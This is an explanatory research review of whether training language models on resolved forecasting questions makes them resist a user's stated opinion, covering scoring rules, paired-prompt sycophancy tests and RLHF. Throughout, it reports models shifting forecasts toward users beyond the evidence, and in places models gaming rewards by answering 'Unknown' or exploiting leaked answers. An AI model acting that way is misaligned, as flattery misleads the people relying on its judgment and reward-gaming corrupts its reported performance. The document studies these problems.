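# Whether forecasting accuracy training makes models resist user opinion pressure

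## The question, and how a shift toward the user is measured

Developers can train a language model to forecast by having it assign probabilities to future events and scoring them once the outcomes are known. Suppose an anonymous user gives an AI adviser trained this way some briefing papers, asks how likely a minister's bill is to pass, and gets 60%. The minister then asks the same question with the same papers, but adds that she is sure the bill will pass. Does she also get 60%, or something closer to 80%?

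The minister can still delay the vote or use favours to win over waverers, and she will choose badly if the model raised its forecast only because she sounded confident. Accuracy training might help because the bill passes or fails whatever she wants, so a score based on the outcome doesn't reward the model for pleasing her. But it might not help if the training questions never include anyone's opinion, because the model then gets no practice at handling one.

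### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred bills a 70% chance of passing and about seventy pass, the forecasts are calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and frequency across groups of forecasts with similar confidence. If a model gives a hundred bills a 70% chance and 60 pass, and gives another hundred a 90% chance and 86 pass, the gaps are 10 and 4 points, so its ECE is 0.07.

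A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about individual events. If a parliament passes 70% of its bills, a forecaster who gives every bill a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, which Brier (1950) proposed for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, also rewards telling the bills apart. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, and lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the bill passes and 0.49 if it fails. Giving every bill 70% averages 0.21, and a forecaster who can identify in advance the bills that will fail will average less.

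The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster can never expect to do better than by reporting the probability she actually holds, and strictly proper if she expects to do worse with any other report. If she thinks the bill has a 60% chance and reports 60%, her expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she reports 90% instead, it is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse. A rule that used the absolute difference instead of the squared difference would reward exaggeration, because her expected score would be 0.48 for reporting 60% but only 0.40 for reporting 100%.

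This is honesty in a narrow sense. The rule rewards reporting the probability the forecaster holds after considering everything, including other people's opinions, and the score doesn't depend on how she arrived at it.

### Two prompts, one difference

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses the word sycophancy for a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways. The difficulty is deciding what counts as unwanted, since agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts agreement as sycophantic only where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Sycophancy in this sense is a tendency to agree with or please the user beyond what the evidence supports.

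The line is harder to draw for forecasts, because nobody knows the right answer yet and the minister may have counted the votes. Some of a model's movement toward her view may be a warranted shift, meaning the amount her opinion justifies as evidence. Anything beyond that is excess shift. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) adds the sensible rule that an update should be judged by the support available when the model answered, regardless of the outcome. The bill passing would not justify a model's earlier jump to 80% on the minister's word alone. Candour means giving the same judgment under pressure as when the model hasn't been told anyone's view, apart from any warranted shift.

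Researchers measure this shift by asking a model the same question twice. The neutral prompt contains only the question and the evidence, and the opinion prompt adds someone's view of the answer. Sharma and colleagues ran an early version on trivia and common misconceptions, adding lines in which the user suggested an answer but said they were really not sure. A wrong suggestion cut accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 the least robust of the five assistants tested and GPT-4 the most.

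Accuracy can measure a shift toward the user only when the correct answer is known. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) instead applied the paired test to stated probabilities, on questions such as how a half-finished negotiation would end or whether a given culture would accept some action. They used three versions of each prompt. The first contained no opinion, the second said that a person with a common first name believed the outcome would occur, and the third replaced that person with "I".

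An opinion shift is the log-odds of a forecast under the opinion prompt minus its log-odds under the neutral prompt, with the sign set so that movement toward the stated view is positive. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% is about 1, and 88% is about 2. Percentage points are easier to read, but they understate changes near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 53% is a shift of 0.12, while going from 95% to 98% is a shift of 0.95. The second is a much bigger change of mind because it cuts the chance that the event doesn't happen from one in twenty to one in fifty. Log-odds also fit Bayes' rule, under which evidence of a given strength changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever the starting probability.

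Models seem to behave this way too, at least roughly. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, added a line to multiple-choice questions in which somebody suggested an answer, and sampled three small reasoning models hundreds of times on each. The average shift toward the suggested answer stayed about level for starting probabilities anywhere between 10% and 90%. (Their probabilities are the frequencies with which a model picked an answer over repeated runs, which need not equal the number it would state if asked.)

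The table converts the average total shifts that Atwell and colleagues found for three models, from no opinion to the user's opinion, into percentages.

| Model | Opinion shift (log-odds) | From 20% | From 60% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.152 | 23% | 64% | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.398 | 27% | 69% | 93% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.161 | 44% | 83% | 97% |

If the model gives an anonymous user a forecast of 60%, a shift of 0.15 means it gives the minister 64%, a difference she might never notice. A shift of 1.16 means it gives her 83%.

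The total shift toward a user's opinion can include movement that a stranger's opinion would also cause. GPT-4o-mini moved by 0.323 when the opinion belonged to a named stranger, and by only another 0.075 when it was the user's own. Llama 3.2 1B barely moved for the stranger, and nearly all of its shift appeared when the user stated the opinion in the first person. The shift toward the stranger's opinion can't simply be labeled warranted and the rest sycophantic, because it measures how much the model reacted to an opinion, which may be more or less than it should have. The researchers also suspect that citing only one side hints at where the user leans, even when the opinion is attributed to someone else.

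The second is noise. The Llama figure of 1.161 comes from asking each question once, with the randomness in the model's output turned off. When the same researchers turned it on and asked each question five times, they got 0.505. A difference of a few tenths between two models measured in different ways may therefore mean nothing.

A small shift toward the user's opinion is not always good, because a model that ignores everyone will pass a test of sycophancy but will also ignore people who have good evidence. Shapira and colleagues ran paired multiple-choice questions on current models and found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When a source described as trustworthy made the same suggestion, Opus 5 still followed it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5.

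### Why training on approval favours agreement

Most assistants go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the answer they prefer from each pair, and a second model, called the reward model or preference model, learns to predict their choices. The assistant then learns to produce answers that this model scores highly. If people tend to choose answers that agree with the user, the assistant learns to agree.

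Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a regression to see which features predicted the answer people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. When they optimised answers against the preference model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy rose and others fell. They also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, so human approval cannot be its only cause.

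The newest re-test weakens this account further. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded the answers in three preference datasets, including the Anthropic one, on how much they agreed with the user. In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws its raters from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement was in cases where agreeing was appropriate. But on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, the Chatbot Arena gap rose to 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Whether raters reward flattery apparently depends a good deal on who they are and what they are rating.

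Even a modest tilt can grow in training, however, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (a separate paper with the same first author as the one on updating), work out when it does. They take prompts in which the user signals a false belief and sort the possible answers into those that endorse it and those that do not. Idealised RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the learned reward and β is how hard the training pushes, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Write a for the share of endorsing answers before training, m₁ and m₀ for the average multiplier among endorsing and correcting answers, and Z for the average over all answers. Then:

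change in the share of endorsing answers = a(1 − a)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Suppose the model initially endorses the false belief 30% of the time, and the multiplier averages 1.5 for endorsing answers and 1 for corrections. Then Z is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.15, and the share of endorsing answers rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 / 1.15, or about 9 percentage points, to 39%. If the reward favours corrections, the same formula shows that the share falls.

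Because of the factor a(1 − a), the same reward tilt adds only about half a percentage point for a model that endorses the belief 1% of the time. Firm knowledge therefore protects a model, which gives some reason to hope that accuracy brings candour. This protection is weaker in forecasting, because the questions worth asking are those on which even a well-informed model is unsure.

When training pressure is weak, the direction of the shift depends only on whether answers that endorse the user's view earn a higher average reward than answers that correct it. Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in reward to comparisons in which a rater chose between an endorsing answer and a correction. Under the standard model of such choices, that difference depends on the average log-odds of the endorsing answer winning, so winning most of the time is not enough. For example, if the endorsing answer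 wins 60% of the time in nine pairings and 1% of the time in a tenth, it wins more often than it loses overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative and the reward favours the correction.

They then tested real reward models by scoring 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers generated for each prompt. The endorsing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts, while on the majority the correcting answers did. Picking the highest-scoring of several sampled answers made the model more sycophantic on the first group of prompts and less so on the others, as the theory predicts. The theory assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation, so it predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

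### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Outcome training scores forecasts against the resolved event instead of a human rater's judgment. This does not necessarily remove a model's habit of agreeing with the user, particularly if the model went through RLHF first. Suppose two models both give 60% on the neutral prompt, and the minister then adds an opinion that has no evidential value. One model still gives 60%, while the other gives 83%. Testing only on neutral prompts cannot distinguish the two models, because their Brier scores on those prompts are identical.

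The hope that accuracy protects the minister combines two claims. The first is that outcome training carries over to prompts that contain opinions, so the same model shows less excess shift after training than before. To test this, researchers need to run paired prompts on both versions of the model, and ideally on a control version that had the same amount of training for some other purpose. The second is that models with better Brier scores on neutral prompts are also more candid. To test this, researchers need to measure the correlation across many models.

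Either claim could hold without the other. The most accurate models might be the most candid because the developers who can afford to build the best forecasters also train directly against flattery. The correlation would then be real, but outcome training would not have caused it. Or outcome training might reduce the excess shift in every model that receives it, while differences in how developers handled human feedback hide the effect in comparisons between models.

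## What an outcome score rewards when the prompt contains an opinion

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model on questions from a prediction market. The model read a question and some news headlines and stated a probability, and its reward was the negative of its Brier score. The prompts did not include anyone's opinion about the answer. By itself, a reward like this does not teach a model what to do when the minister announces that her bill will pass.

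### Training without opinions

A model that ignores the user's opinion and one that adds 0.8 to the log-odds whenever the user predicts yes can make identical forecasts on neutral prompts. If training uses only neutral prompts, both models earn the same score, and adding more neutral questions won't change that.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) points out that even fresh samples from the training distribution cannot separate models that all do nearly perfectly on it. Such models can still differ a lot on data from other distributions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) examined models that predict medical risk from genes and do about equally well on the training population. Their performance on British test data had a rank correlation of only 0.135 with their performance on non-British data.

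So if outcome training on neutral prompts changes how a model treats opinions, it does so as a side effect. There is a decent argument that it will, because the same parameters produce the answers to both kinds of prompt, so training on one kind should affect the other. Guo and colleagues showed this in a small artificial model by rewarding it for choosing whatever answer a hint suggested. Every prompt in that phase of training contained a hint, but the model's answers to prompts without hints also changed substantially.

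But a side effect can leave sycophancy exactly where it was. Guo and colleagues split the final response to a hint into three parts, and the same accounting works for outcome training:

opinion shift after training = A + B − C

Here A is the opinion shift before training, B is how far training moved the forecast on the opinion prompt, and C is how far it moved the forecast on the neutral prompt. All three are in log-odds toward the user's view. Suppose the untrained model gives the bill 45% on the neutral prompt and 60% after the minister says yes, so A is 0.61. Training then lowers the neutral forecast to 30%, which makes C −0.65. If the forecast on the opinion prompt falls by the same amount, it goes from 60% to 44%, and the opinion shift is still 0.61. The minister gets a different number, but her opinion has as much pull as before. If training has no effect at all on the opinion prompt,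 she still gets 60% and the shift doubles to 1.25. (On other questions training will raise the neutral forecast, so this last effect may cancel out on average.)

Resistance therefore requires the model to learn to give less weight to opinions, not just to forecast better on both prompts. It may learn this if practice at forecasting builds a general habit of judging what each piece of text reveals about the event. Atwell and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a language model on the predictions of an ideal Bayesian reasoner seemed to help on other tasks too. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) also finds that fine-tuning on a Bayesian model's outputs produces nearly Bayesian behaviour, but that standard fine-tuning on the true answers falls short. Outcome training also gives the model the true answer and never the right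 probability, though a Brier reward punishes overconfidence in a way that copying correct answers doesn't. Still, it would be rash to assume that training on outcomes builds the habit.

A habit of using the text in the prompt could even make a model defer more to user opinions. Shapira and colleagues searched two open models for the weights that most supported sycophantic answers, and set 1,000 of them, out of billions, to zero. The models deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, including correct ones. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same, compared with 70–85% when they reran the original search with different random seeds. A forecasting model is rewarded for reading the headlines and moving its probability. If that strengthens its tendency to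 update in general, the minister's opinion may also move its forecast more.

The same researchers also told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. A user's false belief moved the answer by a similar amount in both cases. This undercuts the simplest reason to expect an impartial score to help, which is that it removes the user as someone to please. A model that gives opinions too much weight as evidence will keep doing so for an impartial grader until it learns how much weight they deserve.

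A model's earlier habit of agreeing with users may also survive the training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small open model on maths, science questions and tool use, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies given answers. Both methods produced similar gains on the new task, but supervised fine-tuning weakened old abilities, while reinforcement learning hardly changed results on unrelated benchmarks. They argue that reinforcement learning reweights answers the model already gives, so it tends to find the solution closest to the original model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the effect to training on the model's own current answers.

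This would preserve unwanted old behaviour, such as flattery, as well as useful behaviour, such as writing code. Turtel and colleagues also penalised the model for moving away from a reference version of itself. The benchmarks in *RL's Razor* covered knowledge and skills, so they are indirect evidence about a tendency to agree. Even so, training on neutral prompts probably leaves most of that tendency in place.

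### Training with opinions

Things change once the training prompts contain opinions, because then the score depends on how the model uses them. Let q be the probability of the event given both the evidence and the opinion. If the model reports p, then

expected Brier score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is uncertainty that no forecaster can avoid. The second is the penalty for reporting anything other than q. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, notes that under the Brier score this penalty is zero only when p = q. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) states the equivalent result that no forecast computed from a set of inputs has a better expected score than the probability of the event given those inputs. The minister's opinion is now one of the inputs, so a model that ignores it will lose points if the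 opinion contains information about the event.

How far should the model move? *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of how decision-makers can use expert advice, treats an expert's opinion as a piece of data whose force depends on the expert's credibility. Bayes' rule makes this exact. When the user says yes,

odds after the opinion = odds before it × P(she says yes if the event will happen) / P(she says yes if it won't)

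Both probabilities on the right are conditional on the evidence the model already has. Now suppose that she calls events correctly with probability r, whether or not they happen, and that her mistakes are unrelated to the model's evidence once the outcome is fixed. The ratio becomes r/(1 − r), and taking logarithms gives

warranted shift = ln(r / (1 − r))

This weight is zero for a user who is right half the time, 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time and 1.39 for one who is right 80% of the time. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that the formula gives the best weight for an expert's vote when the experts judge independently. The weight is negative for someone who is usually wrong, because that person's choices still carry information, as *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*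 (2025) observes. If a user is right only 40% of the time, her yes is a reason to lower the forecast.

It is easy to mistake the minister's overall accuracy for r in this formula. Suppose she says that every bill will pass, and parliament passes 70% of them. She is right 70% of the time, but she would have said yes regardless of the outcome, so the ratio is 1 and the warranted shift is zero. Her yes warrants a shift toward her view only if she says yes more often before bills that pass than before bills that fail.

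She may also be a good judge who has read only the briefing papers that the model was given. If her opinion rests entirely on those papers, the model's forecast already uses that evidence, and moving it further toward her opinion would count the evidence twice. Berend and Kontorovich call independence the only truly restrictive assumption in their setting, and real users surely violate it more often than any other.

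*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) describes a related mistake with users who state a probability instead of a plain yes. Suppose the minister and the model both start at 70%, the share of bills that pass, and private information raises her estimate to 80%. In log-odds, her information adds 0.54, the difference between 80% and 70%. If the model's own evidence has lowered its estimate to 30%, it should add 0.54 and report 42%. Adding the full log-odds of her 80% would give 63%, because that counts the shared starting point twice.

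### What a wrong shift costs

Suppose the neutral forecast is 0.30, the user says yes, and r is 0.6. The odds before her opinion are 3 to 7. Multiplying by 0.6/0.4 gives 9 to 14, so the warranted forecast is 0.39. If she had said no, it would have been 0.22. The average of the two forecasts, weighted by how often she would give each answer, is exactly 0.30, so listening to her doesn't bias the forecasts.

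A model that shifts by 0.8 log-odds forecasts 0.49 instead. About half of that shift is warranted. The excess raises the expected Brier score by the squared distance from the warranted forecast, (0.49 − 0.39)², or about 0.009. If her opinion carries no information, the warranted forecast stays at 0.30 and the same shift raises the expected score by about 0.035. That is a serious loss by the standards of the field, since Turtel and colleagues' best model improved on its starting point by 0.025.

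The table repeats the calculation for users of different accuracy, and adds the cost of ignoring them.

| r | Warranted shift | Warranted forecast | Cost of staying at 0.30 | Cost of shifting by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.41 | 0.22 | 0.006 | 0.071 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.035 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.000 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.110 | 0.021 |

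At r = 0.6, a model that ignores the user scores almost as badly as one that shifts twice as far as it should. At r = 0.7, a shift of 0.8 is almost exactly right, though it would be sycophantic if the user knew nothing about the question, and ignoring the user worsens the score by 0.04 per question. Judging whether a shift of 0.8 is sycophantic therefore requires some idea of how informative the user's opinion was.

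These differences are also hard to detect because individual outcomes are noisy. At r = 0.6, the bill passes 39% of the time, and when it does, the model that said 0.49 gets a better score than the model that said 0.39 (0.26 against 0.37). It takes about 400 resolved questions like this one before the expected difference between the two models reaches two standard errors. If the opinion is worthless, about 95 questions are enough to show that ignoring it is better. A large training set can therefore teach a model to ignore worthless opinions, but a few hundred opinion prompts within it may not be enough to teach the model how far to move toward an informative one.

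### Why rank can be evidence

The argument so far applies to anyone with the same r as the minister, but her office is also relevant to the forecast. She may have private information, such as a count of the votes, and she can help bring the event about.

One question Turtel and colleagues discuss is whether Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference with Macron. If Trump himself had asked the model that question and added that he would, a model that didn't change its forecast would be showing poor judgment rather than independence.

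The minister has less control over her bill, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose that, among bills with a neutral forecast of 0.30, ministers say they are sure of success for 60% of those that later pass and 20% of those that later fail, because they save such declarations for bills they intend to fight for. The ratio is 3, the warranted shift is 1.10 in log-odds, and the forecast should rise to 0.56. The score doesn't depend on whether ministers are well informed or merely powerful. If declarations like hers precede success in the training data, accuracy training correctly teaches the model to defer to ministers on those questions.

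*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) also doesn't count shifts that new evidence justifies as sycophancy, such as a patient coming to believe a doctor's diagnosis. It contrasts the patient with an employee who has met the clients and is nearly certain that a deal will fall through, but tells a boss who is convinced it will succeed that there is still hope. This is a clear enough case of sycophancy if the boss has only his conviction to offer. But a boss who can cut the price might save the deal, so his conviction may be evidence that it will go through.

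Botas and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their own tests by choosing claims about which users are unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, such as whether daily social media use makes adolescents more anxious. They also screen out prompts that add evidence. A user's rank has no bearing on whether such a claim is true, so the warranted shift is close to zero and nearly all of any shift the model makes is excess. A minister asking about her own bill, by contrast, probably knows relevant things the model doesn't, so her opinion can warrant a larger shift.

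Even a warranted shift can mislead the user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a user who tells a chatbot what she believes, receives data that the chatbot selected by assuming the belief is true, and treats that data as independent evidence. She is then using her belief as evidence for itself, even if she reasons perfectly from what she thinks she was given.

Something similar can happen with an honest forecast. The 0.39 in the worked example already includes the user's opinion. If she treats it as independent of her opinion and adds that opinion again, she ends up at 0.49, where the model that shifted too far would have put her. And if a forecast has risen to 0.56 because ministers fight for the bills they vouch for, a minister who reads it and eases off removes the reason for the rise. She would be better served by seeing both the neutral forecast and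 the one that takes account of her.

### Which opinions the developer puts in

What a model learns about opinions therefore depends on where the training opinions come from. Suppose the developer tosses a coin to attach a yes or a no to each question. The opinions are then unrelated to the outcomes, so the warranted shift is zero and any movement toward the user's opinion worsens the score on average. This training favours full resistance, which becomes a problem when an informed user later consults the model. In the worked example, ignoring a user who is right 70% of the time worsens the score by 0.04.

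Attaching a wrong opinion to every question teaches a model to be contrarian, because a user who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right. The score rewards the model for moving as far as it can from whatever the user says.

Training on genuine opinions teaches the model how much weight to give its users' opinions on average. If half the users are right 70% of the time, the other half are right 50% of the time, and nothing in the prompt tells them apart, users are right 60% of the time overall. The best available forecast in the example is then 0.39 whenever a user says yes. That is too high when the user is guessing, since the forecast should stay at 0.30, and too low when the user is informed, since it should rise to 0.50. The score alone can't fix this, but it rewards the model for picking up any cue that separates the two groups.

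A model can use rank as a cue to who is informed. If the informed half are ministers and the others are junior staff, and the prompts identify them, the best model gives ministers 0.50 and junior staff 0.30. Training for accuracy alone has taught it to defer to status. This works as long as rank goes with knowledge. When a transport minister asks about a court ruling she has no special information on, the same deference produces an excess shift of 0.85. A developer can discourage this by including questions on which senior people know no more than anyone else, or by assigning job titles at random. Random titles make rank useless as a cue but still leave the model a reason to use genuine opinions.

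A model should fully resist a user's opinion only when the opinion adds nothing to the information the model already has. Otherwise, its forecast should shift as much as the opinion warrants, and a developer who trains the model not to shift at all makes it less accurate.

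## Language models trained on resolved events: what was trained and what was tested

Of five research projects from 2025 and 2026, four trained models to forecast real events, and the fifth used a closely related reward on factual and mathematical questions. All five report better calibration. None reports a test with a user's opinion in the prompt, so they provide no direct evidence on whether the minister would get 60% or 80%.

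### From a resolved question to a reward

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues built the prediction-market model mentioned in the previous section from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. They trained it on about 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, where people bet real money on events, and about 90,000 synthetic ones. Each prompt paired a yes-or-no question with earlier news, and the reward was the negative Brier score.

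A single score is weak evidence of whether the reasoning was good, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecast scores badly. Both learning algorithms in the comparison therefore judge a forecast against a baseline for the same question. In Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), the model answers each question several times, and the baseline is the average reward of the group. Suppose that in four attempts the model gives the minister's bill a 30%, 50%, 60% and 80% chance of passing, and the bill passes. The rewards are −0.49, −0.25, −0.16 and −0.04, with an average of −0.235. The 80% forecast is 0.195 above the average and the 30% forecast is 0.255 below it, so training makes the reasoning behind the 80% forecast more likely and the reasoning behind the 30% forecast less likely.

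Standard GRPO also divides these differences by their standard deviation. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues left this step out because it can make a group of nearly identical forecasts change the model as much as a group of widely differing ones. Their other algorithm, ReMax, instead uses as its baseline the reward for the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next word. They also added guardrails to keep training stable.

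The 30% forecast may have been the best possible, yet it still scores poorly if the bill passes. Training works because this kind of bad luck averages out over thousands of questions. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, warn of a related problem: forecasting models can earn rewards without learning to reason properly. Even bad reasoning has a decent chance of reaching the right answer to a yes-or-no question.

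An ensemble of seven runs of the ReMax model reached a Brier score of 0.190 on recent questions, about 0.025 better than the model before training and better than much larger models. Calibration also improved greatly. In a betting simulation on 1,265 Polymarket questions, the model made $52 on $433 of one-share bets. Almost all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the price implied. When market prices were close to 0% or 100%, betting against them did no better than chance.

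The prompts gave the model a question and some news, but not the market price, which the researchers used when deciding which bets to place. Although the model disagreed with the crowd and made money, it never had to maintain its forecast after reading an opposing view.

### How much of the gain is better calibration

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) automatically generated 5,120 training questions and 500 test questions from news articles. A separate model with access to later news decided how each one had turned out. The forecaster was Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Each of its prompts contained a yes-or-no question and text dated before a cutoff. They trained the forecaster with GRPO, using four attempts per question.

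Their reward was the log score, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, but it penalizes misplaced certainty much more. If a bill fails, a 99% forecast that it would pass scores −4.6 and a 90% forecast scores −2.3. The Brier scores for the same forecasts are close, at 0.98 and 0.81.

On 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179, a 27% reduction, and cut the ECE from 0.218 to 0.104. On the 500 generated questions, the Brier score fell from 0.243 to 0.198 and the ECE from 0.173 to 0.060. Asking the untrained model seven times and taking the median improved its forecasts little or not at all. The trained model also beat an untrained Qwen3 model seven times its size.

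Always answering 50% earns a Brier score of 0.25, so the untrained model was barely better than that on Metaculus. Poor calibration was a large part of the trouble. The Brier score contains a penalty equal to the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the gaps are about the same size throughout, the penalty is simply the ECE squared, which on Metaculus is 0.047 before training and 0.011 after. The difference is 0.036, about half of the total improvement of 0.068. (This is a rough estimate, because the gaps were surely not all the same size.)

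Better calibration could reduce the minister's influence even if the model learned nothing about ministers. Suppose the untrained model is overconfident, and training teaches it to halve all its log-odds. Before training, it gave the bill an 80% chance on the neutral prompt and 90% when she said it would pass, a shift of 0.81 in log-odds. After training, it gives 67% and 75%, a shift of 0.41. If her opinion carried no information, the whole shift was error, and halving it benefits her. But the model would also move half as far in response to a reliable count of the votes. A paired test would show more resistance to her opinion, but the researchers would also have to test the model's response to good evidence to find out why.

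### Rewarding an answer and its confidence together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did not train on future events, but their reward has spread to forecasting. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model answers a question and states its confidence q that the answer is right. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

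reward = c − (q − c)²

There seems to be a loophole. A model could give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence and get a perfect Brier score. The c at the front closes it. If an answer has probability p of being right, then

expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is a penalty that is zero when q = p, so honest confidence is best for any given answer. The remaining term, p², is largest for the answer most likely to be right.

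Damani and colleagues prove this and show that replacing the Brier term with the log score would not work. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would then earn 0. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with an honest 60% confidence, would earn −0.07 on average, so the model would do better to be wrong on purpose. The log score is safe for a forecaster like Qwen3-32B in *Future-as-Label*, which has to give a probability for the event in the question and can't choose an easier answer to be graded on.

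They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. Each prompt contained eight paragraphs, most of them irrelevant, and the researchers had removed none, one or both of the paragraphs that the model needed. The ECE was 0.53 before training, 0.37 after ordinary training that rewarded only correct answers, and 0.03 after RLCR. The ordinary model was right 63% of the time and RLCR's was right 62% of the time, so the better calibration cost almost nothing. (An ECE of 0.37 at 63% accuracy is what you would expect from a model that claims to be certain of everything.)

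On six other question sets, ordinary training raised the ECE from 0.40 to 0.46, while RLCR lowered it to 0.21. A separate run on 15,000 maths problems had similar results. The reward seems to have caused most of the improvement, since telling the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty only reduced its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34.

The irrelevant paragraphs are the closest RLCR comes to training a model to resist opinions, because they gave it practice at ignoring useless text. But whoever wrote an encyclopedia paragraph about the wrong person isn't insisting on an answer or waiting for the model to agree, as a user might be.

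### Open-ended questions and live questions

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model to forecast using OpenForesight, a dataset they built of about 52,000 questions drawn from news articles, such as who would be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. The model had to name an answer and give its probability. When trained with the RLCR reward alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples.

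Under the original formula, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.01, so the model had little incentive to guess instead of answering "Unknown". The researchers added one point for a correct answer, which raises the expected reward for the same guess to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

The training prompts contained the question, some background and zero to five extracts from news articles published at least a month before the question resolved. The researchers also added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The data needed cleaning because over 40% of the questions they had selected revealed the answer in their own text. Training on uncleaned questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the revealed answer instead.

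The finished model, OpenForecaster-8B, got a better Brier score than OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on 302 new questions from news outlets that had not supplied the training data. Its calibration also improved on three benchmarks unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA (obscure facts), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), and MMLU-Pro (a range of academic subjects).

Chandak and colleagues also checked whether the model's forecasts for events up to 2028 were consistent with each other. One check rewords a question without changing its meaning, so the probability should stay the same, which is a little like the paired test for opinions. Training reduced inconsistency on this check by 33% on one measure and 17% on another. Other checks test whether, for example, a model that gives the bill a 60% chance of passing also gives it a 40% chance of not passing. On these, inconsistency rose by 46% and 37%. Training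 therefore made the model less sensitive to some irrelevant changes in the prompt and more sensitive to others. The overall improvement is also uncertain, because the main text reports 44% and 19% on the two measures, while the appendix reports 15% and 4%.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, had their agents search the web themselves, whereas researchers in the projects described so far chose what the model read. Each evening the system issued up to 500 questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall between 84 and 85°F. The agent had to search at least once and then state a probability. The next evening, the system collected the outcomes it could find and updated the model. The reward was the negative Brier score, and an answer without a valid probability got −1, the same as a wrong answer given with complete certainty.

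Han and colleagues trained three small models this way for eight days. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration all generally improved on a common set of 500 questions. The prompts contained no user opinions, and the researchers removed background descriptions to avoid giving hints. But the agents could look up betting odds on sites such as Polymarket. The researchers acknowledge that this could be a big advantage and leave its effect to future work.

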